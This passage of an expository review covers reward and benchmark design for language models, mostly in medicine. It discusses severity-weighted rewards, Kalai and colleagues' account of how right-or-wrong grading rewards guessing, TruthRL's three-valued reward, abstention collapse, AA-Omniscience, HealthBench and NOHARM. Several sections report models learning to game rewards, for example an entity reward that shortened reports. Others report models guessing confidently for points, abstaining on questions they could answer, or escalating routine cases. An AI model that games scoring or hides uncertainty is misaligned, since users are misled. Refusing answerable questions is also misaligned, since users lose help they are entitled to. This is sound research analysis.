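Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, a little fluid around the other lung and an enlarged heart. One report misses only the collapsed lung and another misses only the enlarged heart. If all three findings have equal weight, both reports score 0.80. If the collapsed lung has a weight of 3 and the other two findings have a weight of 1 each, the report that misses the collapsed lung falls to 0.57 and the other rises to 0.89.

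The formula treats missing a collapsed lung and reporting one that isn't there as equally bad. A clinician might disagree, since a false alarm may lead to another scan while a missed collapse can kill. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that gives users some control over the trade-off between missed and false findings when the model writes the report.

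In ablations of the RadFlow version, average agreement with radiologists' reports is better when the reward for the conclusion is on. The ablations don't include a separate count of missed emergencies or a comparison of severity weights with equal ones, so they can't show whether the weights made reports safer.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards. Three improved every measure of report quality. The fourth, which compares the medical entities in a report with those in a reference, improved only its own score and led to very short reports.

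### Who sets the weights

Clinicians often have little direct influence over these weights, and a word or finding can get a high weight for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, the 2026 radiology reward in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* gives more weight to findings that are rare in the data. This may raise the weight of a collapsed lung, but it may also raise the weight of a harmless abnormality, while a common and dangerous finding gets less weight.

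*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives more of a report's advantage to words likely to carry the diagnosis, whereas GRPO normally reinforces every word equally. One version favours words that are distinctive within the group of sampled reports, and another uses a classifier's sensitivity to each word. But if a report with one invented finding scores highest in its group, the invented word may be the most distinctive and get the strongest reinforcement.

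In Baichuan-M3, a text-similarity model sets the claim weights, but human experts review new rubric criteria. A model drafts these criteria after looking for flaws in high-scoring answers. A criterion enters the changing part of the rubric only if the model being trained violates it often, and leaves when violations have almost stopped. This keeps training focused on current problems, but a criterion for a rare and deadly mistake may never be added, so a fixed core of criteria has to cover such mistakes.

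Future Doctor's *Chinese Medical AI Team's MedGPT Tops Global Rankings in New Clinical Benchmark* (2026) describes CSEDB, a benchmark with 30 indicators weighted from 1 to 5 by clinical risk. Fatal drug interactions, for example, have a weight of 5. The indicators were developed with help from 32 clinical experts. Future Doctor helped build the benchmark, and its own model ranked first on it.

Xu and colleagues tested directly how much the choice of weights matters. They scored pairs of answers that people had already ranked, using four sets of weights:

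| Essential : important : extra : dangerous or wrong | Correct rankings for each incorrect one |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 2 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 : 2 | 3 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 : 3 | slightly under 3 |
| 3 : 2 : 1 : 3 | slightly over 3 |

Doubling the weights on essential content and on dangerous or wrong content raised accuracy from about 67% to 75%, and increasing them further made almost no difference. The exact weights therefore seem to matter less than whether serious errors count for more than minor ones, at least for average agreement with human rankings.

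The same scoring system ranked about 77% of pairs correctly when one answer lacked a core topic, but only 56% when the difference was a medical risk. A separate fact judge in the project caught 34.55% of false claims. If a scorer caught dangerous errors at that rate, doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 would produce an average deduction of 0.69 per error, less than an undoubled penalty would produce with reliable detection.

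## Scoring a wrong answer below "I don't know"

Baichuan-M3 and RadHiera have to estimate how serious each error is. Factual questions with one right answer allow a simpler hierarchy, in which a correct answer scores highest, an abstention second and a wrong answer lowest. Abstention here means saying "I don't know" for lack of knowledge, not refusing a request that could do harm. Many training rewards and most popular benchmarks still use only two values, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

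### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or blank one. A student with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by leaving the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

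Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. If the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 28 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model with a 10-point scale, on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Letting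 the model search for information doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than "I don't know" when the search fails.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and make a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

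$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model that wants the highest score should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. The average scores for three levels of confidence are:

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
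| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip. The formula gives 3, and a cost of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

The three outcomes rank in the same order whether a wrong answer loses 0.1 points or 9, but the confidence threshold for answering rises from about 9% to 90%. As with ProMedical's penalty, how much risk the model should take depends on the distances between the scores as well as their order.

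How far a wrong answer should score below "I don't know" depends on the use. A programmer who can run a suggested command in a safe test environment loses little if it fails, while someone on warfarin who asks whether a painkiller is safe may have no way to check the answer. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions instead, so that even an arbitrary value is fair. They also acknowledge that their scheme gives all wrong answers the same penalty, whether the error is in a date or a drug dose.

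A model that is 80% confident should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but not if it is 9. If the instructions don't state the confidence threshold, the model has no basis for choosing. A model tuned to one hidden penalty will do badly under another, but when the threshold is stated, the same model can do well under different penalties by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest testing it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

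Even a stated threshold helps only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a model has 95% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 70% of them right. It answers them all and loses an average of 2 points per question. A model that has 80% confidence but would be right 95% of the time abstains, and gives up an average of half a point per question. At high thresholds, overconfidence can therefore lose many more points than excessive caution.

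### TruthRL's comparison of two and three values

A controlled test of the idea in training came in the same month. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a project of the University of Virginia and Meta, used GRPO to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two rewards:

- The two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".
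- The three-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The three-valued reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In larger groups, the abstention's advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so the 50% threshold applies within each group without anyone measuring the model's confidence. With one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90 for each wrong answer. If two were correct and one wrong, the abstention's advantage would be negative.

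Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The results for Llama on CRAG with documents were:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
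| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The two-valued reward produced the most accurate model but almost eliminated abstention. Adding the third value halved the share of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The pattern was similar across all four question sets with documents. Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued one cut Llama's wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and its correct answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. For Qwen, wrong answers fell from 50.1% to 14.6% and correct answers from 47.9% to 37.6%.

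By abstaining on more questions, both models avoided between three and four wrong answers for each correct answer they lost. They would have been right on only about a fifth of those additional questions, well below the 50% threshold, so most of these abstentions were worth making.

The two rewards differ only in the value they give an abstention, so this comparison isolates the effect of that value better than the medical experiments isolate the effect of their vetoes. Judge models graded the answers for correctness, but results were similar with three different judges. The finding also partly held on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model trained with the three-valued reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%, while the untrained model got 83.0% right.

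R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously failed, did much worse there, abstaining on 91.3% of the problems and solving 2.4%. It gave wrong answers to only 6.4% of the problems, about half the rate of the three-valued model, but that rate was low because it answered so few. Nearly three-quarters of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Variants of the reward

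Wei and colleagues also changed the value of an abstention while keeping +1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers. This moves the threshold. If an abstention earns 0.5, for example, a correct answer gains only 0.5 more and a wrong one loses 1.5, a ratio of three to one, so the model should be at least 75% confident. The last two columns below score the same answers at two different costs per wrong answer, in points per hundred questions:

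| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward because it scores best when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. That penalty implies a threshold of 50%, the same as in training with the neutral reward. At a penalty of 3, the model trained to be more cautious scores higher, so the abstention they call excessive at +0.5 would be appropriate where errors do three times as much harm.

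Wei and colleagues also tried giving the full +1 for abstaining on questions the model seemed unable to answer. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. Adding this rule to the three-valued reward lowered the average score, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, from 25.6 to 23.2 and left the rate of wrong answers almost unchanged. They think the rule didn't help because the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. The same rule raised the two-valued reward's score from 4.5 to 11.7, still far below the 25.6 of the simple three-valued reward.

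### When a model stops answering

Later work shows that the same reward can make a model abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) describes training with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, in which the abstention rate rises sharply at the start and never comes back down. On hard questions, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstention has a positive advantage whenever it scores higher than a wrong answer. If the model is right 5% of the time when it answers, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

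Designers want a model to abstain on hard questions, but it may start abstaining on easy ones too. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens. A model doesn't learn a separate decision for each question, so training it to say "I don't know" on hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. If answering everything would lose points on average, the net effect of training can be to push the model towards abstaining.

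The usual safeguard, a term that keeps the model close to where it started, doesn't prevent this. In their analysis, if $a$ is the probability of answering, both the effect of the reward and the pull back towards the original model contain the factor

$$a(1-a).$$

The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The pull toward answering weakens along with the reward, so the model can keep declining to answer for a long time. The average reward still looks healthy. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model that answers everything and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2, and its average rises to 0 if it stops answering.

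Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They used 500 questions that the model could answer and mixed hard questions into the training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal only from the hard questions. All three repetitions gave the same result.

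In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It kept abstaining for roughly 6,000 steps and then started answering again, so the collapse isn't always permanent. These experiments used training mixtures built to meet the conditions for collapse, and they made the model choose between answering and abstaining with its first word. Models that can abstain in their own words may behave differently.

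It isn't clear why TruthRL avoided the collapse. Che and colleagues point out that it used a penalty of 1, and that answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. That seems right when the model has retrieved documents, since untrained Llama scored 5.3 on CRAG with them. But without documents, untrained Qwen scored −17.4 on CRAG, and training with the three-valued reward still raised its score to 16.2. If the training questions were similar to the test questions, an average loss isn't enough to cause a collapse. This is consistent with the analysis by Che and colleagues, who treat an average loss as one of several necessary conditions.

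Raising the penalty also has less effect than the threshold formula predicts, because GRPO cancels most of it, as in Doctor-R1. When a model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer among the abstentions. Whatever the penalty, GRPO reinforces that answer if it is correct as strongly as it discourages it if it is wrong. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, so a designer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold gets a 50% threshold in this situation.

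### Adjusting the reward or asking for confidence

Several successors adjust the reward to what the model can do. *KARL* ties it to a changing estimate of the model's knowledge. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 minus the estimated chance of success. Abstaining therefore earns 0.7 on a question with an estimated success rate of 30%, and 0.2 on one with a rate of 80%. A further penalty lowers this reward when the training batch shows signs of collapse. *TIAR* (2026) changes the advantages instead. Che and colleagues list it with TruthRL as a method that reduced hallucination without runaway abstention.

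Researchers have also kept using the simple three-value reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical multiple-choice questions, with and without earlier fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses TruthRL's reward as a baseline, with an adjustable value for abstention.

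Another approach is to make the model answer every question in training and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. In the version that Che and colleagues analyse, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

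where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the stated confidence and $\alpha$ is the weight on correctness. Whoever deploys the model can then choose a threshold and replace answers below it with "I don't know". A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds.

The correctness term is necessary because the Brier term alone can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but it earns 1 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0. Che and colleagues show that a weight above 1 on correctness always gives a higher expected reward to an answer that is more likely to be right.

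They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, on the same mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of questions it answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the model's confidence from its internal state and didn't test whether a model can learn to report it reliably in words.

### Benchmarks that subtract points for errors

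Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark with a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which had 6,000 questions from 42 subjects such as law, health and software. A grading model sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$), and the score is

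$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so the threshold for answering is 50% confidence, but the prompt doesn't state this. The sample in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tells a model that lacks the answer to say so clearly, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A cautious model could reasonably conclude that it should answer only when almost certain, and would lose points by abstaining at 70% confidence. Kalai and colleagues warn against leaving the penalty unstated in this way.

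At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score. The published rates also show what would happen if the same answers carried a penalty of 3:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | +4.8 | −58 |
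| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

With a penalty of 3, the small Haiku model moves ahead of all three larger ones, although it has less than half as much knowledge. The models might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated the higher penalty. A model that never answered would score 0 whatever the penalty, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth out of 36 on their index. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

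Scores have risen much higher since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% correct, and its score implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would outscore Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%.

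A model can give fewer wrong answers without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic and English models, uses the reverse measure, the share of such responses in which the model abstains. The Jais 3 models mostly abstained when they couldn't give the right answer, while two of the three frontier models tested usually guessed.

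Including this hallucination rate in a combined score can make the score fall when a model improves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall Intelligence Index and the absence of hallucination 5%. Suppose a model gets 68% of questions right and 22% wrong and abstains on 10%. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%, and accuracy and the absence of hallucination together add about 8.4 points to the index. If the model then learns the answers to all the questions it abstained on, it gets 78% right and still 22% wrong. Every response that isn't correct is now a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate rises to 100% and their contribution falls to 7.8 points. Dividing the wrong answers by all questions would prevent this, because replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer would then always raise the score.

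## Harm in the scores of medical benchmarks

AA-Omniscience gives every wrong answer the same penalty. Medical benchmarks can rank errors by harm more easily, because doctors often write or check the grading rules. The best-known one, HealthBench, does this only partly. It adds and subtracts points, so a model can offset dangerous advice with good advice on other matters. A later benchmark, NOHARM, rates the harm of each action a model might recommend or leave out, and most of the severe harm it finds comes from omissions.

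### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each criterion in a rubric has a nonzero value from −10 to +10, positive for content the answer should contain and negative for content it shouldn't. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade Google's AI search summaries, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

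GPT-4.1 decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation. The score for conversation $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij} > 0} w_{ij}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the value of criterion $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator is the largest number of points the answer could earn. The final score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

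In HealthBench, a single conversation can have a negative score, so a harmful answer can lower the average more than a blank one. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) explains that LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, removes this difference by raising negative scores to 0 before averaging. If a model gets 0.9 on one case and −0.5 on another, its average is 0.2 under HealthBench's rule and 0.45 under LiveMedBench's.

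Because the score is divided by the number of positive points available, the same dangerous advice lowers the score less in conversations whose rubrics offer more positive points. A ten-point penalty lowers the score by 50 percentage points if the rubric offers 20 positive points, but by only 10 if it offers 100.

OpenAI checked the judge against 60,896 grades from physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". If 90% of criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested 52 cases and found agreement of about 0.67 between judge models and physicians and 0.73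 among physicians.

These checks cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the sample from *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and a criterion about a particular drug interaction would usually be one of them.

### When other points offset a dangerous recommendation

Here is an invented rubric for the person on warfarin with a sore knee, applied to the two answers from the start:

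| Criterion | Value | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains likely causes | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Suggests suitable exercises | +7 | 7 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs | +9 | 9 | 0 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Warns against ibuprofen | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total out of 45 | | 22 (49%) | 13 (29%) |

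The long answer wins easily, although it gets the largest penalty on the scale and earns nothing for painkiller advice. The penalty would have to exceed 19 points to reverse the order. In ProMedical, Geng and colleagues object to this weakness. HealthBench has more than 11 criteria per question on average, so an answer can usually earn far more than ten points on other criteria, and the dominance condition fails.

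A scale that stops at 10 also leaves little room to score vital information well above information that is only useful. In a sample rubric from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model gets 10 points for listing urgent warning signs after a car accident and 8 for stating that the pain followed the accident.

Additive scoring has advantages, though. Anyone can trace a score to individual criteria and recalculate it with different weights. Additive scoring also rewards complete answers. In the example, an answer that leaves out the warning signs loses 9 points, nearly as many as one that recommends ibuprofen, whereas many tiered rewards treat every omission as a lesser fault.

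Additive scoring is also less sensitive than a veto to mistakes by the judge. If GPT-4.1 wrongly reported an ibuprofen recommendation in a perfect answer, the score would fall from 100% to 78%, while a veto would reduce it to 0. Even physicians often disagree about criteria, so additive points are a reasonable way to measure average quality, but they are a poor measure of how often a model is dangerous.

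A benchmark can add up points and still treat the worst errors separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures apart from the score so that they don't disappear in the average. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) go further in *GAPS*, a benchmark of 92 questions about lung cancer. Answers earn points for required, recommended and optional content and lose points for three lower levels of error, but any critical error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, sets the score for that question to 0.

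Since GAPS also raises negative scores to 0, a dangerous answer ties with a useless one, as in OpenAI's safe-completions. Even with the override, GAPS still counts critical errors separately. Claude Opus 4 triggered 3.3% of the criteria for critical errors on factual questions and 25% on questions with incomplete or conflicting evidence. The 25% is about four of 16 criteria, so it is very uncertain. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near zero on both kinds of question.

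### Errors that no criterion covers

A penalty or override has no effect if the rubric doesn't mention the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested how often this happens in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then had another model insert one clinical error into each answer, changing nothing else. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance. They then graded both versions using the benchmark's normal method.

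Ties were the most common result. The original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. If a tie counts as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where 50% would mean that the rubric doesn't distinguish between the versions. The figure was close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of clinicians' chats that has only about two criteria per question. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not visibly change the score.

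Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of the errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed especially strongly about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics most often missed. A physician writing a rubric can foresee a missed emergency but can't list every wrong number a model might give.

Farrow and colleagues also searched for evidence on each claim, much as Baichuan-M3's reward does. Among pairs with tied rubric scores, the search method extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and a veto based on this method would have rejected all of those answers, though some of the flagged claims may have been real errors.

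The wording of a penalty can also hide repeated harm. Dixit and Hosseini point out that when one negative criterion lists several bad statements, a model loses the same number of points whether it makes one of them or all of them. In MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental health conversations, more than half of these "at least one of" lists are penalties. Splitting the benchmark's combined criteria into separate items changed scores by less than two points and did not change the ranking of models, so the wording matters more for judging a single dangerous answer than for comparing models.

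### How NOHARM counts severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from possible actions instead of qualities of the answer. It uses 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and doctors merged the duplicates and checked the result. The final list has 4,249 actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a particular antibiotic.

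Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale that combines whether its benefits outweigh its harms with how serious the harm would be if the model got it wrong. At the low end of the scale, the harm comes from taking the action, and at the high end, from omitting it. For a simple urinary infection, for example, prescribing opioids is harmful, and so is failing to give a suitable antibiotic.

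An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Otherwise, it moves down to moderate. A case counts as severely harmful if the model makes at least one severe error in it, whether a harmful recommendation or an omission. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the infusions and involving her oncologist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested trying again at a slower rate.

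Wu and colleagues updated the study in 2026 with newer models and altered versions of each case. The new version covers 20 language models and four medical tools that look up sources, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

| | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 | 24 |
| Cases with severe harm, best system | about 9% | 2.9% |
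| Cases with severe harm, worst system | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Cases with severe harm if the advice is to do nothing | about 29% | 37% |
| Share of severe errors that are omissions | 76.6% | over 80% |

The two columns don't show a clean trend because both the systems and the scoring changed. The current figures vary widely, and advising no action does worse than any system tested. These figures come from a selected set of difficult consultations, so they don't estimate how often AI advice harms patients in practice.

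The 2025 version also had a safety score that worked like a veto. Each case started at 1 and lost a weighted amount for every harmful error, down to a minimum of 0. One severe error reduced the score to 0, however good the other recommendations were, and several moderate errors could do the same. Unlike the override in GAPS, this veto applied to severe omissions as well as dangerous recommendations.

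The main score in the 2026 version allows some compensation again. It is a severity-weighted F1, which combines how many of the recommendations were appropriate with how many of the appropriate actions the model covered. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one action whose omission would be severe, three whose omission would be moderate and four whose omission would be mild. The total weight is 52. If a model recommends nothing harmful, its score depends on what it leaves out:

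- If it misses only the severe one, it covers 28 of 52 and gets an F1 of 0.70.
- If it misses all four mild ones, it covers 48 of 52 and gets 0.96.

With equal weights, the results would be 0.93 and 0.67, which puts the more dangerous plan ahead. Wu and colleagues chose their weights partly because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. That gives these weights a firmer basis than those in most training rewards, but enough smaller successes can still offset a severe error, so the separate rate of severe harm is still needed.

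### Where an omission belongs

Many tiered designs put omissions in a lower category than safety. ProMedical counts completeness under proficiency. In GAPS, an answer that omits something essential only loses points, while one that makes a dangerous recommendation scores 0. The checkup framework explicitly leaves omissions out of its medical safety category. Schmidgall and colleagues penalize a missed critical question less than a hallucination, and their trained interviewer still often missed such questions.

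If NOHARM's figures are typical, this ranking puts most of the severe errors in the wrong tier. In the 2025 data, harmful recommendations made up 23.4% of severe errors. A reward that halved these recommendations and changed nothing else would reduce severe errors by only about 12%. If the same reward also made the model more reserved and severe omissions rose by a little over 15%, the total wouldn't fall.

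Models can be too restrained. Wu and colleagues measured restraint as the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable, and found that safety was highest at intermediate levels. OpenAI's o3 mini had the most restraint of any single model, but gave every important recommendation in only 28% of cases. When Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to be less restrained, its safety improved.

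A better reward function would classify errors by their consequences. Failing to order a critical test would go in the same tier as recommending a dangerous drug, while a minor omission would still count as a coverage error. Doctor-R1's judge already counts some omissions as safety failures. NOHARM's ratings show how to classify errors this way systematically, but they required three doctors to judge every action in every case.

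There are reasons not to apply the 77% figure everywhere:

- The benchmark's structure accounts for part of it. A model that chose actions at random would also make 64% of its severe errors by omission, because the cases contain many important actions to miss.
- The share depends on the model. In the 2026 data, severe errors were more often omissions in weaker models than in stronger ones.
- The cases come from doctors who needed specialist advice about what to do next. Someone asking about a sore knee may face more danger from one bad recommendation than from an incomplete plan.

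Moving every omission into the top tier would also be a mistake. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, told Fortune (2026) that errors of omission should be as close to zero as possible, but the easiest way for a model to achieve that is to recommend every test and send everyone to hospital. Cortico (2026), a Canadian healthcare company, found something similar with its benchmark MedSafe-Dx, where GPT-5.2 had the highest safety pass rate of 11 models, at 97.6%, but unnecessarily escalated 71% of routine cases and still missed five of 156 urgent ones. A reward for covering critical actions therefore needs a penalty for unnecessary ones, which NOHARM provides by rating both.

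### Do better models cause less severe harm?

Models that do better on general benchmarks tend to score higher on safety, but the correlation is moderate. Across the models in the 2025 version of NOHARM, safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Each benchmark therefore accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety scores. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had no significant correlation with safety scores.

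AMBOSS, a medical information company, reports that its system LiSA has both the highest severity-weighted F1 in the 2026 ranking, at 86.15%, and the lowest rate of severe errors. Some agreement between the two measures is expected, because the F1 score already weights a severe omission 24 times as much as a mild one. An average with equal weights could easily agree less well with the rate of severe harm.

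*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that all ten models had a better average safety score than the hospital ward. The six best models put patients at severe risk in at most 11% of cases, half the ward's rate, but none avoided such cases completely. Language models did the scoring. When their scores were calibrated against a panel, the severe-risk rates for both the ward and the models fell below 3%, so the ordering is more reliable than the percentages.

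In MedSafe-Dx, the model with the highest diagnostic accuracy had the lowest safety pass rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview included the right diagnosis among its top three in 87.2% of cases, but its safety pass rate was 62.4%. It could name a dangerous condition and still fail to treat it as urgent. The 250 cases were simulated, but the scoring used fixed rules rather than a judge model.

An average can also hide poor results in rare situations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, of which about 15 (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis. If a model's score on those 15 fell from 60% to 0%, its score on the full benchmark would drop by less than 0.2 percentage points.

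## Rewards that put format or coverage first

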